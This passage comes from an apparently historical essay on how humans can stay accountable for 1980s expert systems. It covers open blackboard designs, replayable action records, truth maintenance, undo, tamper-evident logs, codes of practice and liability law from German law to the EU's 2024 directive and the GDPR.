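2. Any knowledge source that can use these sounds joins a waiting list. One of them recognises words.
3. The scheduler picks the source that looks most useful and runs it. The word source writes two hypotheses on the next level, "four candles" (0.6) and "fork handles" (0.5).
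4. The new hypotheses bring in a source that contains the stock list. The shop doesn't sell candles, so this source lowers the first hypothesis to 0.2.
5. The cycle repeats until one hypothesis explains the whole order well enough, or no source has anything to add.

A shop assistant who looks at the blackboard can see both hypotheses, including the one the program is about to reject. If the sources label their entries, the assistant can also see that the rejection is based on the stock list, which may be out of date if candles were delivered that morning. In principle the assistant could correct the rating on the blackboard, and the other sources would continue from the corrected rating. Programmers can also replace the stock list without rewriting the word source, because the sources communicate only through the blackboard.

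The blackboard doesn't show what happens inside a knowledge source, which may be ordinary program code. The scheduler may also cause an error if it stops before using the stock list. A later system, BB1, made its scheduling more open by also using a blackboard to decide what to do next.

### Sandewall's small units and shared agenda

In a blackboard system, each application has its own shared data. The Swedish computer scientist Erik Sandewall wanted the operating system to provide something similar for every program on the machine. Sandewall (1988), in *Future Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, an address to a European conference, proposed the following principles:

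- **Small units.** The operating system should store many small objects instead of large files. Each expert-system rule, e-mail message, database query and spreadsheet definition would be a separate object.
- **Referability.** People and programs should be able to find each object in several ways, rather than by a single file name that they have to remember.
- **Public data structures.** The operating system should manage more of the data that programs share, so that a program in any language can use it.
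- **A shared agenda.** One of these public structures should list the future tasks of both the computer and its user, in partial order of time.

The order is partial because only some tasks have to wait for others. To prepare for a user's Friday meeting, for example, the computer must collect the sales figures before it prints the report, but it can book the room at any point. Sandewall put the user's and the computer's tasks in one place because the computer often has to prepare material for something the user will do. He also imagined an operating system that makes its own plans and puts them on the agenda. If a step fails, the planning program receives an account of the problem and revises the plan. Because the user and the program work on the same data, it has to be flexible enough for people to express what they want and structured enough for the program to process.

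He applied the same principles to robots. A vehicle needs fast processes to keep it on the road, while slower planning software decides where it should go. The difficulty is letting the planner intervene without throwing the vehicle off balance. In his design, the operating system keeps a simple blackboard of values such as speed and position, and runs small processes that update them at regular intervals. Because these values and processes remain separate while the vehicle is moving, the planner can change some without stopping the rest.

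Sandewall's reasons for all this were about software technology. Expert systems were hard to bring into everyday use, and their connections to ordinary databases and programming languages were narrow and clumsy. He thought AI researchers should work with the makers of spreadsheets and database tools, who would benefit from the same reforms. He did not mention responsibility, and the intervention in his robot came from another program.

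Still, his principles would help someone who has to answer for a system. If each rule is a separate object, a physician can complain about one rule and a specialist can correct it. The agenda could be even more useful. An explanation usually comes after the decision, but the agenda shows an action before the machine carries it out, so a supervisor who reads it can delete a mistake. In a closed loop, this works only if the action stays on the agenda long enough for someone to read it.

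### Hewitt's open systems

Carl Hewitt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the word "open" in a different sense. His open systems were organisations in which no single part has a complete view, and his main example was the office. In *Offices are Open Systems*, Hewitt (1987) proposed due process as a central activity in how organisations handle information.

Hewitt's writings of this period divide an organisation's knowledge into microtheories, each simple enough to state exactly. He expected computers to need many thousands of them, which would contradict one another, and he didn't think anyone could merge them into one consistent theory of the world. Participants would instead debate and negotiate, comparing the rules and assumptions behind each conclusion to see which ones support or undercut it. MYCIN's designers had dealt with the same problem by making one expert the "knowledge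 czar".

In McCarthy's cholera case, the recommendation of tetracycline assumes that the patient will live long enough to finish taking it. In a debate, a second microtheory, about fluid loss, would undercut this assumption, but somebody would still have had to supply that microtheory.

McCarthy (1987), in *Comments on Carl Hewitt's "Organizational Semantics"*, found Hewitt's approach "rather undeveloped" as a distinct way of doing AI, but thought it might still be worth presenting because the more developed approaches could all fail. A harder problem for responsibility is that participants in a debate may never agree, since Hewitt didn't assume any fixed common standard for judging rival microtheories. In a hospital, someone has to end the discussion, treat the patient and answer for the choice.

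### What openness costs

A user who can see everything may still miss what matters. Fischer and Herczeg wrote that the scarce resource is people's attention, not information. A physician who could browse all 450 of MYCIN's rules would have trouble finding the three that affected one patient. The Stuttgart systems therefore used filters. D&I showed a person's private details on one form and their career on another, and PLANER let students define their own filters. A filter can also hide errors, so users need to be able to switch it off.

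Openness also takes a lot of work to build. Fischer and Herczeg gave figures for the Dipmeter Advisor, an expert system that interpreted measurements from boreholes. They reported them as shares of the development effort:

| Part of the system | Share |
| --- | --- |
| User interface | 42% |
| Knowledge base | 22% |
| Production environment | 15% |
| Feature recognition | 13% |
| Inference engine | 8% |

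The interface took more than five times as much effort as the inference engine, and 72% as much as everything else combined. These figures come from only one system, and they don't show how much of the effort went into openness, since any program needs some kind of interface. But they suggest that a company could save a good deal of effort by leaving openness out.

Users who can change a knowledge base can also damage it. In the simplified streptococci example, two rules gave a total certainty of 0.736. Suppose a physician who has seen several false alarms lowers the strength of Rule 1 from 0.7 to 0.3. The same patient now gets:

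0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

0.24 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.24) = 0.544

A colleague who uses the program the following week sees 0.544 and may not know that anyone has changed the rule. If the colleague decides against penicillin and the patient dies, responsibility is much harder to assign. The original expert chose 0.7, the first physician changed it, the hospital allowed the change, and the colleague relied on the result. The manufacturer can argue that this is no longer the system it supplied.

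Automatic checks catch some of these errors. D&I could reject a company as somebody's spouse, but it could not detect that a clerk had entered the wrong person, and it would then have copied the mistake into that person's record. The guide to tools for building expert systems from NIST, the American standards institute, covered facilities for analysing and maintaining knowledge bases. Such tools can examine the structure of the rules, but someone who knows medicine has to judge whether 0.3 is a sensible number.

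Giving users different permissions is a partial answer. In D&I, clerks were meant to enter facts, while an expert on the organisation's work changed the concepts. Riekert also built ZOO, a graphical editor mainly for knowledge engineers, which could let advanced users change an application within limits. Smith's *On the Development of Commercial Expert Systems* makes a similar distinction, based on experience with the Dipmeter Advisor, between subject experts who can extend the knowledge and people who can build the system itself. A hospital could let every physician read the rules and propose changes, and let two specialists approve them.

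Most users can then no longer change the rules themselves and have to ask someone else, which was Riekert's complaint about conventional software. But they would ask a colleague who understands the medical problem, rather than a programmer who might not. This restriction seems reasonable when many people share the same rules, but a student who changes PLANER's model of their own interests doesn't need anyone's approval.

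People who can change a system's rules also bear more responsibility for them. A specialist who notices a dangerous rule and has permission to correct it can't blame the original author for leaving it there. A manufacturer could abuse this by selling a poor knowledge base with a good editor, then saying that the customer was free to fix it. The physicians using it might lack the time and skill to do so, and would take the blame for a system they controlled only in theory.

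Recording the author of each change, as MYCIN's designers did for each rule, helps to prevent this because it distinguishes the manufacturer's rules from the hospital's. The specialist who approves a change should sign it too, or the physician who proposed it may have to answer for it alone. The hospital also has to keep earlier versions of the knowledge base, since the rule an investigator reads today may not be the one the program used when the patient died.

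## Records from which past actions can be reconstructed

A hospital that keeps every version of its knowledge base can find the rules a program used on the day a patient died. To explain the program's advice, the hospital also needs a record of what the physician typed and what the program did with it.

Fischer and Herczeg complained in 1986 that people based important decisions on output that nobody could check and that lacked an *Entstehungsgeschichte*, a history of how it came about. They wanted a system to know enough about itself to explain its own actions, and they wanted people to be able to call its statements to account (*zur Rechenschaft ziehen*, a phrase normally applied to people). Since a program can't answer for anything, this makes most sense as a demand for a history from which people can work out who should answer. Fischer and Herczeg also recognised that knowledge-based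 systems are complex because the world they model is complex, so a system has to hide most of this complexity from its users and still let them question any statement it makes.

The requirement that a system's behaviour be reconstructable doesn't specify what the system would have to store. A reasonable answer is an action history, which is an ordered record of the system's inputs, reasoning steps, actions and human interventions. The behaviour is reconstructable if this record is enough to work out afterwards what the system did and why.

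### Four levels of record

Suppose a program controls the pressure in a chemical vessel. One of its rules opens a relief valve when the pressure exceeds 8 bar. At 10:14:07 one morning the valve opens, and hot vapour burns a fitter working near the outlet. The true pressure was 7.6 bar, but a faulty sensor was reading 8.1. A month later the plant's engineers raise the threshold to 9 bar, and after that the fitter's lawyer asks why the valve opened.

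How well the plant can reply depends on the level of its records:

| Level | What the plant keeps | What it can find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log of outputs | Each action and its time | The valve opened at 10:14:07. |
| Trace of reasons | The facts and rules behind each action | The sensor read 8.1 bar, and a rule opened the valve above 8. |
| Exact replay | Everything that influenced the program | The same program with the same data opens the valve again. |
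| Replay with one element changed | The same, plus a way to substitute a value | With a reading of 7.6 bar, the valve stays shut. |

A log of outputs is easy to keep and shows whether and when something happened. It is of little use when the complaint is that the program did nothing, because there is no entry to look up.

MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands used a history tree, which recorded the reasons for what the program did. Scott and colleagues wrote that where the order of events matters, such a record must preserve it, along with the reason for each event. In one of their examples, a physician asks how MYCIN concluded that an organism is *E. coli*. The physician's answer to question 9 had given this some support (0.3), and three rules then raised the total to 0.47, 0.55 and finally 0.74. For each of these three conclusions, MYCIN lists the last question it had asked beforehand (questions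 20, 22 and 24). An investigator can therefore tell that the total reached 0.55 before question 23 was asked, so the answer to that question did not contribute to it.

A trace contains only what its designers decided to record. An investigator who replays the system, by running it again from its record, can stop the program at any step and look at values that nobody thought to record. The investigator can also check the trace against the replay. If the reason recorded in the trace doesn't match what the program does in the replay, either the trace or the replay is wrong.

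By the mid-1980s, there were tools for replaying a history with changes, designed to help people recover from their own mistakes. *Concepts and Implications of Interactive Recovery* describes COPE, a program development system that kept a script of the user's commands, which the user could edit and run again. Another system, by Vitter, had a "Skip" command that reran the history without selected steps. An investigator could use the same technique to find out whether a particular step had mattered.

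### What a replay needs

We can write one step of a program's operation as follows:

next state = F(state, input, knowledge-base version, human intervention, chance choices)

F is the program, including the inference engine. If the five items in brackets are the same, the next state will be the same too. To replay the whole morning up to the accident, an investigator needs the starting state and the other four items for every step. The record needn't contain the later states, because the program calculates each one from the state before it. But if one item is missing at one step, every state after that step may be wrong.

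In the case of the valve, the items are these:

- **State.** This covers whether the valve is open and anything the program remembers. If the rule required two high readings in a row, a replay that began between them would start with the wrong count, and the valve might stay shut.
- **Input.** This is mainly the sensor reading, but also the time of day if any rule uses it.
- **Knowledge-base version.** The threshold was 8 at the time of the accident and is 9 now.
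- **Human intervention.** An operator may have switched the valve to manual, or changed a setting an hour earlier.
- **Chance choices.** A program might check its sensors in random order. Most programs calculate their "random" numbers from a starting number, so the plant only has to record that number.

F must also stay the same. If the plant has replaced the inference engine, or moved it to a computer that rounds numbers differently, the investigator needs the original engine or computer. A plant can easily store a copy of the old program, but providing a computer that can still run it twenty years later is harder.

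With a complete record, the investigator can run the program three times:

| Replay | Reading | Threshold | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As it happened | 8.1 bar | 8 bar | Valve opens |
| With today's rule | 8.1 bar | 9 bar | Valve stays shut |
| With the reading corrected | 7.6 bar | 8 bar | Valve stays shut |

An investigator who carelessly loads the current knowledge base gets the middle result and can't explain the accident. The program seems to have had no reason to open the valve, so the investigator may suspect that the valve stuck or that an operator opened it and won't admit it. With the version in use that day, the program opens the valve again, which shows that it followed its rule. If the investigator then corrects only the sensor reading, the valve stays shut. The fault was therefore in the sensor, and the investigator can ask who was supposed to test it.

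The table contains two changes that would each have prevented the accident. Replay shows what the action depended on, but people need a standard to decide which of those things was at fault. That is fairly easy here, because the sensor was supposed to measure the pressure and didn't, whereas the engineers had approved the 8 bar threshold. If they had known for years that 8 bar was too low, they would share the responsibility.

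The program's record contains only the sensor's reading of 8.1 bar, so even a perfect replay would reproduce the error. To establish that the true pressure was 7.6 bar, the investigator also needs a reading from a second gauge, or a test showing that the sensor reads 0.5 bar too high.

Changing one element also limits how far the replay can go. If the valve stays shut in the replay, the next recorded reading no longer applies, because it came from a vessel that was losing pressure through an open valve. The replay can show what the program would have decided at 10:14:07, but not what would have happened by 10:15. To work that out, the investigator has to simulate the vessel, and the simulation may omit something important, as Thompson warned.

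### Truth maintenance

Rerunning a program is a laborious way to find out which conclusions depended on one false reading. In the 1970s Jon Doyle of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed truth maintenance, a method by which a program stores each belief along with the reasons for it. *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle, 1978) set out the main ideas, and his 1979 paper gave the fullest early account.

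Each belief can have several justifications. A justification lists other statements that must be "in", meaning that the program currently believes them, and statements that must be "out", meaning that it has no valid reason to believe them. "Out" is different from false. A program that has no information about a sensor fault doesn't know that the sensor is sound, but it can assume so until it learns otherwise. The justifications for opening the valve might look like this:

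| Belief | Justification |
| --- | --- |
| The sensor reads 8.1 bar | Direct input |
| The sensor is working | "The sensor is faulty" is out |
| The pressure is 8.1 bar | The sensor reads 8.1 bar, and it is working |
| The pressure is too high | The pressure is 8.1 bar, and the threshold is 8 |
| The valve should open | The pressure is too high |

Suppose a technician reports that the sensor is faulty. The program withdraws its assumption that the sensor is working, then follows the justifications and withdraws the beliefs that the pressure is 8.1 bar, that it is too high and that the valve should open. It keeps the belief that the sensor reads 8.1 bar, which is still true. It would also keep the conclusion about the valve if there were another justification for it, such as a fire next to the vessel.

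The program can also trace justifications backwards. If a second sensor reads 7.6 bar, the program has two contradictory beliefs about the pressure. It traces them to the assumptions that the two sensors are working, records that these assumptions can't both be true, and withdraws one of them. The contradiction doesn't show which sensor is broken, so the program may withdraw the wrong assumption. Doyle's program also treated every contradiction as the result of an assumption. If the designers had entered the threshold as a plain fact, the program would never have withdrawn it.

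de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, removed the need to choose. Johan de Kleer, of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, had the program label each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. The pressure of 8.1 bar would have the label "first sensor working" and the pressure of 7.6 bar the label "second sensor working". Both beliefs can stay in the database, and the program rules out only the combination. To find out what follows if the first sensor is faulty, it selects the beliefs that hold without that assumption and doesn't have to redo any reasoning. This is close to replay with one element changed, but only for conclusions the program has already drawn.

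De Kleer had come to the problem from finding faults in electronic circuits. His earlier program LOCAL first assumed that every component worked and predicted the circuit's behaviour from that. When a measurement contradicted a prediction, at least one of the assumptions behind the prediction had to be false, which narrowed the fault to a few components. The best next measurement was the one that would reveal most about the remaining assumptions. An investigator could treat the pressure sensors, the valve and the wiring in the same way.

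Doyle and de Kleer wanted programs to solve problems more efficiently and were not writing about responsibility. In a small puzzle that de Kleer used as an example, trying every combination took 24 time-consuming calculations and ordinary backtracking took 14. He showed that keeping better records made eight of those 14 easy to avoid. But the records are also useful for accountability. In Doyle (1977), *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, the recorded justifications make it possible to pinpoint the assumptions behind any particular belief, which someone who has to answer for a decision needs to know.

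However, truth maintenance is designed to keep a program's beliefs up to date. Doyle later wrote that such a system can reconstruct the information "derivable" from given information, which may differ from what the program had concluded at a particular moment. Once the technician has reported the fault, the program rightly no longer believes that the valve should have opened, but the investigator needs to know that it did believe this at 10:14:07. The program therefore also has to record when it adopted and withdrew each belief.

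### What undo can't reverse

Withdrawing the belief that the valve should open does not help the fitter. Fischer and Herczeg wanted users to be able to undo a system's actions on request. They were thinking of work such as design and planning, where people often can't judge a step until they see its result, so they need to be able to return to an earlier one.

In an interview with the magazine Dr. Dobb's, the database researcher Jim Gray described the usual method, in which a word processor keeps a journal of every change, including the old values, and restores those values when the user chooses "undo". He added that this works only if the actions are reversible, and that drilling a hole in metal or firing a missile is really hard to undo.

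Gray (1981) divided actions into three classes. An unprotected action, such as writing to a temporary file, doesn't need to be undone. A protected action is one that the system can and must undo if the larger operation fails. A real action can't be undone. Suppose a plant's control program opens a valve, and the escaping vapour injures a fitter. Opening the valve is a real action. If the program also deducts the lost vapour from its stock records, that is a protected action, because the program can restore the old figure. The plant can close the valve, replace the vapour and pay the fitter's medical bills, but these later actions only compensate for the release.

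Real actions also complicate replay. An investigator who reruns the program while it is connected to the plant will open the valve a second time. Database designers had a similar problem, since a system recovering from a crash may repeat commands from its log. Gray argues in *The Transactions Concept* that a system should carry out real actions only after committing to the whole operation, and that the device should record that it has acted and ignore any command to repeat the action. The delay before committing could also give a person a chance to cancel, but the opening of a relief valve can't be delayed for long.

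Undo can remove events from the action history. Suppose the physician who weakened the rule about streptococci later undoes the change. If the editor deletes the change from its journal, an investigator will find the rule at its original strength and be unable to explain why a colleague saw a lower certainty before the undo. The editor should add the reversal to the journal as a new event with its own time and author.

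Designers can't assume that undo has one obvious meaning. Leeman (1986) presents two interpretations of it in *A formal approach to undo operations in programming languages*. Mancini, Dix and Levialdi report in *Reflections on Undo* that undo's behaviour often confuses users and that developers often apply it inconsistently within a single system. Someone who relies on undo to correct a rule may therefore restore something other than what they intended, and should check the rule afterwards.

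### How records fail

The most basic failure is that something influenced the system and nobody recorded it. An operator may have told a colleague by telephone to ignore an alarm, or a technician may have knocked the sensor while cleaning. Designers can partly prevent this by making the program record every input, including the time and data from other programs. They can also check for gaps before an accident by replaying a sample of ordinary days and comparing the results with the log. If the results differ, the record is incomplete. But this test can't reveal events that never entered the program, such as the telephone call.

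When several processes run at once, timestamps may not show the order of events. Suppose an engineer had changed the threshold on the morning of the accident, in the same second as the high reading. The valve would stay shut if the program stored the new threshold before checking the pressure, and open if it stored it afterwards. A log with times to the nearest second wouldn't show which happened first. Clocks on different computers may also differ, so the system should number the events in a single sequence.

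Databases offer a more general remedy. *Paper Review of "A Transaction Model"*, a later commentary on Gray's work, explains that concurrent operations are safe to log if their combined effect is the same as running them one after another in some order. An investigator can then replay them in that order. Enforcing this makes some processes wait for others, which may be unacceptable in a control system. Undo is also harder when several people work on a document at once, because each expects to undo their own last action, but the most recent action may be somebody else's (Prakash and Knister, 1992).

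Full records take up a lot of space. If a plant has 100 sensors and stores an eight-byte reading from each every second, it produces about 69 megabytes a day, while a good personal computer of the mid-1980s had a hard disc of about 20 megabytes. The plant can save space by recording a value only when it changes. It can also delete old readings if it keeps checkpoints, which are complete copies of the program's state. With a checkpoint every hour, an investigator never has to replay more than an hour to reach a given moment. *NREVERSAL of Fortune* notes that checkpoints take time to copy and space to store. It proposes a programming language, Psi-Lisp, in which every basic operation is reversible, so that a program can run backwards without checkpoints. This would help an investigator return to an earlier state, but not recover an input the program never received.

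De Kleer's labels can also grow very large. DeCoste (1991) defines a label as containing only minimal sets of assumptions, so it leaves out any set that contains a smaller one in the label. Even so, a single belief can have up to 252 such sets with ten assumptions and up to 184,756 with twenty. Most beliefs will have far fewer, but a designer can't count on this.

A record detailed enough for replay may intrude on people's privacy. To replay a medical consultation, a hospital has to keep all the patient information the program used. The record from a chemical plant shows how fast each operator reacted and when they left the desk, and a manager could use it to set the pace of work. Fischer and Herczeg were concerned that computers could be used to control people, and they thought the aims of those using the computers mattered more here than what was technically possible. A plant can reduce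 the danger by replacing names with codes, keeping the list of codes elsewhere, and opening the detailed record only after an accident and in the presence of a workers' representative. Deleting the record after a fixed period also protects the operators, but if a patient's or worker's injury appears years later, it may be impossible to reconstruct the cause.

The people who keep the record may also have a reason to change it. If the plant's managers want to hide the sensor fault, they might alter the reading to match the true pressure. A replay would expose this change if the output log were left alone, because a reading of 7.6 bar would leave the valve shut while the log showed it opening. The managers could avoid detection by replay if they also changed the log to match.

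One remedy is to link the entries. The program calculates a digest of each entry, a short number that almost certainly changes if anyone changes the text, and includes it in the next entry. Anyone who alters the reading must then recalculate every later digest to hide the change. If the plant sends the latest digest to its insurer every evening, the insurer can detect the forgery without seeing the data. Linking makes a record hard to change later, but an entry that was wrong from the start, such as the faulty sensor's 8.1 bar, would still pass every check.

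Finally, a complete and accurate record is useless if nobody reads it. Fischer and Herczeg remark that attention is scarcer than information, and this is especially true of logs, which on most days contain nothing of interest. The log may have shown for weeks that the faulty sensor's readings differed from its neighbour's. A program could compare the two sensors and report any difference of more than, say, 0.3 bar, but someone has to choose that limit, and people will learn to ignore the reports if there are too many. The plant also has to give a particular person the job of dealing with the reports, as Digital did with errors in XCON, and enough time to do it.

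### Answering afterwards and acting in time

A record helps people understand past events, sometimes weeks later, but it doesn't give the operator more time or another way to act. By the end of the inquiry, people at the plant may be able to explain the accident to the nearest second, but that wouldn't have given anyone control at 10:14:07. Investigators reconstructed the last minutes of Flight 447 in detail, but the crew had needed to understand their situation while they could still recover from the stall.

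Reconstruction does help people account for their earlier decisions, which are the ones they can answer for, as with the power grid program. The maintenance manager can be asked when somebody last tested the sensor, and the engineers can be asked why they let a single sensor open the valve.

An action history usually begins when the system starts running, long after most design decisions were made. It may include every button the operator pressed but nothing about the meeting at which managers rejected a second sensor. An inquiry that relies mainly on this record is likely to focus on the operator, who may then become what Elish called a moral crumple zone. The plant should therefore keep design decisions in the same archive, along with who made them and why. XPLAIN did something similar when it recorded why it wrote each part of a program.

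Outsiders must also be able to check the plant's account. If only the plant can run the replay, the fitter has to trust the result. An outside expert would need the record, the old knowledge base and a working copy of the program. The manufacturer may object that these are trade secrets, but a court or insurer could appoint an expert who agrees to keep them confidential.

Old records can also improve control over future events. Before the engineers raise the threshold to 9 bar, they can replay every case in which the valve opened and see when it would have stayed shut. If it would have stayed shut in a real emergency, they have a strong reason not to raise the threshold. This test covers only situations that have already occurred, so it doesn't remove Thompson's doubts about unforeseen ones.

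Good records may make managers too willing to let a system act alone, because they can find out later what went wrong. Relying on records in this way may be reasonable for a program that schedules deliveries, since the company can apologise for a late one and correct the rule. But being able to trace a mistake afterwards is a poor reason to let a program open a relief valve near people, and no reason to allow the launch of nuclear weapons on warning of an attack.

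## Professional standards and law

Explanations and detailed records cost money, and companies had little reason to pay for them unless someone required it. In the 1980s, people who wanted humans to stay responsible for knowledge-based systems began to look for rules that would bind the companies that built and used these systems. Some hoped the industry would regulate itself, and others turned to the law.

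### Codes of practice

In *Raising the Standards of AI Products* (1985), Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, and Richard Clutterbuck suggested that companies selling AI products form a self-regulating association. The association would apply a code of practice and treat its past decisions as precedents, like case law. A company's membership would give its customers some assurance of quality. Bundy and Clutterbuck offered the idea as a basis for discussion.

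Precedents suited the problem because nobody could define in advance what made a knowledge base good enough, though people might agree that a particular one wasn't. But an association like this has little power over a company that never joins, and expulsion only harms a member if its customers care about membership. The association also protects the buyer more directly than the patient.

Bundy later joined a working party of the Council for Science and Society, a British charity that studied the social effects of science. Margaret Boden chaired the working party, whose nine members included Mike Cooley, the human rights lawyer Paul Sieghart and the rabbi Julia Neuberger. They published their conclusions in a short book, *The Benefits and Risks of Knowledge Based Systems* (Sherman, Sieghart and colleagues, 1989), which covered finance, law, education, health and the military.

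The working party was most worried about closed-loop systems, particularly military ones such as battle-management programs. The journalist David Tebbutt (1988), in *Will we let expert systems into our lives?*, quotes its warning that nobody can test such a program in a realistic setting, so nobody can know whether it works "until it is too late". Henry Thompson had made the same argument about launch on warning.

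Automated share trading raised a different problem. If all the trading programs sold at the same time, none would be buying and the market would collapse. *Expert systems present a moral maze* (Tebbutt, 1989) reports that the working party also expected programs to start reacting to trends that other programs had created. Testing the programs one at a time wouldn't reveal the danger, because each might do exactly what its owner specified, and each owner could truthfully say that their program had worked.

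The book listed five ways in which a knowledge-based system can fail:

- Its information is wrong.
- Its rules are unreliable.
- It uses a term in a different sense from the user.
- It receives an input that its designers didn't expect.
- It rests on values that the people affected don't share.

The last of these isn't an error in the usual sense. A program that assesses welfare claims might have correct facts and reliable rules but put more weight on preventing fraud than on helping people quickly. A claimant could reasonably object to that priority even if a programmer found no bugs in the program.

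The working party made 13 recommendations, ranging from education to industry standards and codes of practice. It wanted people to start thinking about how to regulate the construction and use of these systems, especially those open to the public. It also proposed legislation to prevent people from being misled about the nature of publicly available systems, and discussed Whitby's code of conduct for AI practitioners. But it was "pleasantly surprised" to find few dangerous or undesirable applications.

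*Knowledge Engineering Review* printed three assessments of the book in its *Book reviews* (Ravetz, Neale and colleagues, 1990). Richard Thomas of the University of Leeds found the recommendations sensible but often short-term. He thought the book would have carried much more authority if it could have ruled out knowledge-based systems for safety-critical work. Jim Hawkins complained that it dealt almost entirely with systems that the public would meet. He expected private systems, each affecting only a small group of people, to vastly outnumber them.

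John Nicholls of Oxford University was the most critical, calling some of the recommendations too tentative, too vague or too impractical to adopt. He also feared that builders would ignore the warnings in the rush to install new systems. His criticism of the recommendations seems fair where the working party only asked people to think about regulation, since that gives nobody a duty. Its proposal about misleading the public was more definite, but a system can be described accurately to the public and still act without supervision. Nicholls also doubted that showing users a chain of reasoning would help. Few of them could evaluate it, he wrote, so it would merely make the system look more correct.

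### Fox's requirements

In *Safe expert systems*, an editorial in the same journal, John Fox (1990) was concerned about catastrophes whose causes nobody could establish afterwards. He set two requirements for responsibility. If a decision leads to an error, people must be able to find out why, and "where it is practical and appropriate", a skilled supervisor should be able to override the system. To make this possible, people should be able to examine the options the system considered, its data, assumptions and conclusions, the purpose of the decision, and why the system used the method it did.

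Fox doubted that builders could meet these requirements just by copying experts. Decades of research had shown that people, including experts, are poor at judging probabilities and can forget relevant facts. Decision theory offers an alternative, which is to choose the action with the best expected result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a patient has a serious infection. Leaving an infected patient untreated does 100 units of harm, and treating a healthy one does 5. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity the other two outcomes do no harm:

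Expected harm without treatment: 0.1 × 100 = 10

Expected harm with treatment: 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

The program should therefore recommend treatment, as it would whenever the chance of infection was above about 4.8%. If an expert habitually waited until the chance reached 20%, a program that copied the habit would do worse by the expert's own values. A supervisor can also see the figures of 100 and 5 in the calculation and dispute them, whereas a rule to treat above 20% does not show how its author weighed the two harms.

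Still, Fox wanted to find out how good human decision makers achieve what they do and then improve on it with sound theory, rather than let formal theory replace the study of experts. Good experts know when to make an exception, while classical decision theory is inflexible when something unanticipated happens. In McCarthy's cholera case, a program could calculate the best antibiotic but leave out fluids because nobody had listed them as an option. Fox thought even a clever combination of logic and probability was not enough for fully autonomous decisions.

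The weak point is his phrase "where it is practical and appropriate". Overriding a system is least practical when it acts within a second, so its builder could use this exception to leave the override out.

### What commercial builders did

*Künstliche Intelligenz im Härtetest der kommerziellen Praxis* (Frederichs and Rader, 1993) reports on interviews with commercial developers of expert systems for the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe. The developers were increasingly leaving out the explanation component, once considered indispensable, and moving away from purely rule-based systems and standard shells. The move away from shells probably made explanations rarer still, because shells usually came with WHY and HOW commands, which developers who started from scratch had to build.

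Knowledge-based programs were also merging into ordinary data processing, where nobody would recognise them as AI. Frederichs and Rader found this alarming, because AI researchers had been less strict about reliability than engineers. It is also a problem for regulators, because a code for "expert systems" has little effect if companies stop using the name.

Frederichs and Rader had wanted to study expert systems in use, but they found few, and many of the users they found still regarded their systems as experiments. Their evidence therefore comes mainly from the companies selling the systems. It suggests that market demand alone wasn't enough to keep explanations in the systems, but it can't show whether users missed them.

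### Who pays for the harm

Goebel and colleagues searched the largest German legal database for judgments on expert systems and found none. They started from the report of the Bundestag's technology-assessment commission and had to use the law on doctors, software and books to infer what a court might decide.

In their hardest case, an expert system contains an error, a physician uses it without making any mistake, and the patient is harmed. In law, negligence means that someone failed to take proper care. Under strict liability, the victim has to show only that a product was defective and caused the harm. The patient had these possible claims:

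| Claim | Against | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of contract | The physician | The physician did nothing wrong |
| Breach of contract | The developer | The patient has no contract with the developer |
| Producer liability, developed by the courts from the law of negligence | The developer | The system may not count as a product |
| Strict liability under the German act of 1990 | The manufacturer | The act covers only movable things, and perhaps not software |

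Producer liability depended largely on whether an expert system counted as a product, like a drug pump, or as advice, like a textbook. Germany's highest civil court had left open whether such liability covered the information in books. Goebel and colleagues thought expert systems were probably not products, because the knowledge in them was one expert's and people could interpret it in different ways. Using it properly took experience, so they thought developers should supply such systems only to specialists.

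Even if the system counted as a product, the patient would have to prove that it was defective. Many rules in a knowledge base are heuristics, and whether one is wrong or merely out of favour may depend on the court adviser's school of medicine. The physician's involvement makes it harder to prove that the system caused the harm, because a physician who passes on a wrong diagnosis has made the same error as the system.

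The expert and the knowledge engineer were even further from the patient. Goebel and colleagues asked whether a knowledge engineer is more like a doctor, who needs a licence to treat patients, or a medical journalist, who needs no particular training to write about medicine. They expected the courts to decide that building a medical system isn't practising medicine, because the builder never deals with a particular patient's illness. They were uneasy about this and wanted to extend the medical profession's training rules to developers. But if expert systems counted as media, press freedom might limit what the state could demand of their makers.

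They concluded that using an expert system increases the user's responsibility. The physician decides whether to buy the system and when to consult it, and must interpret its output with its abilities and limits in mind. Judges would also fear leaving the patient with nobody to claim from. This reasoning protects patients, but it puts most of the burden on the physician, who is least able to find an error in the system's rules.

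Goebel and colleagues therefore suggested an approval scheme, which need not be run by the state. They also considered an insurance pool, funded by everyone from the expert to the user, that would compensate harmed patients without anyone having to establish cause or fault. Patients would certainly be paid sooner, but accountability would suffer because nobody would have to explain what went wrong.

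The European Union has since answered the main legal question by counting software as a product in its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. These rules remove several of the obstacles in the table, though the directive still doesn't treat information itself as a product. Victims can get compensation, but they get an explanation only as far as they need one to prove their claim.

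### The right to contest a program's reasoning

France regulated automated decisions before most expert systems existed. Its data processing law of 6 January 1978 barred courts from basing any decision that assessed a person's conduct on an automated profile of that person. Public authorities and private companies could use a profile in such decisions, but not as the only basis. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

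The word "reasoning" brings this very close to what Fischer and Herczeg demanded eight years later. Someone who was refused a benefit could challenge the rule as well as the facts. But the ban covered only assessments of human conduct, so it would not have applied to MYCIN choosing a drug or a program opening a valve. An official could also comply with the ban by adding some other ground to the computer's result. The law gave rights to the person affected but did not address whether the official understood enough to take responsibility.

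In Germany, the Bundestag's commission asked whether people should have a similar right to learn the rules a system applied to their data. Correct data could still produce a false conclusion if the rules were dubious. Goebel and colleagues thought there were good legal reasons for such a right and that it would help users check a system's suggestions. They expected developers to resist disclosing rules to competitors, so establishing the right would probably require a statute.

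The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, has provisions on both human responsibility and transparency. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

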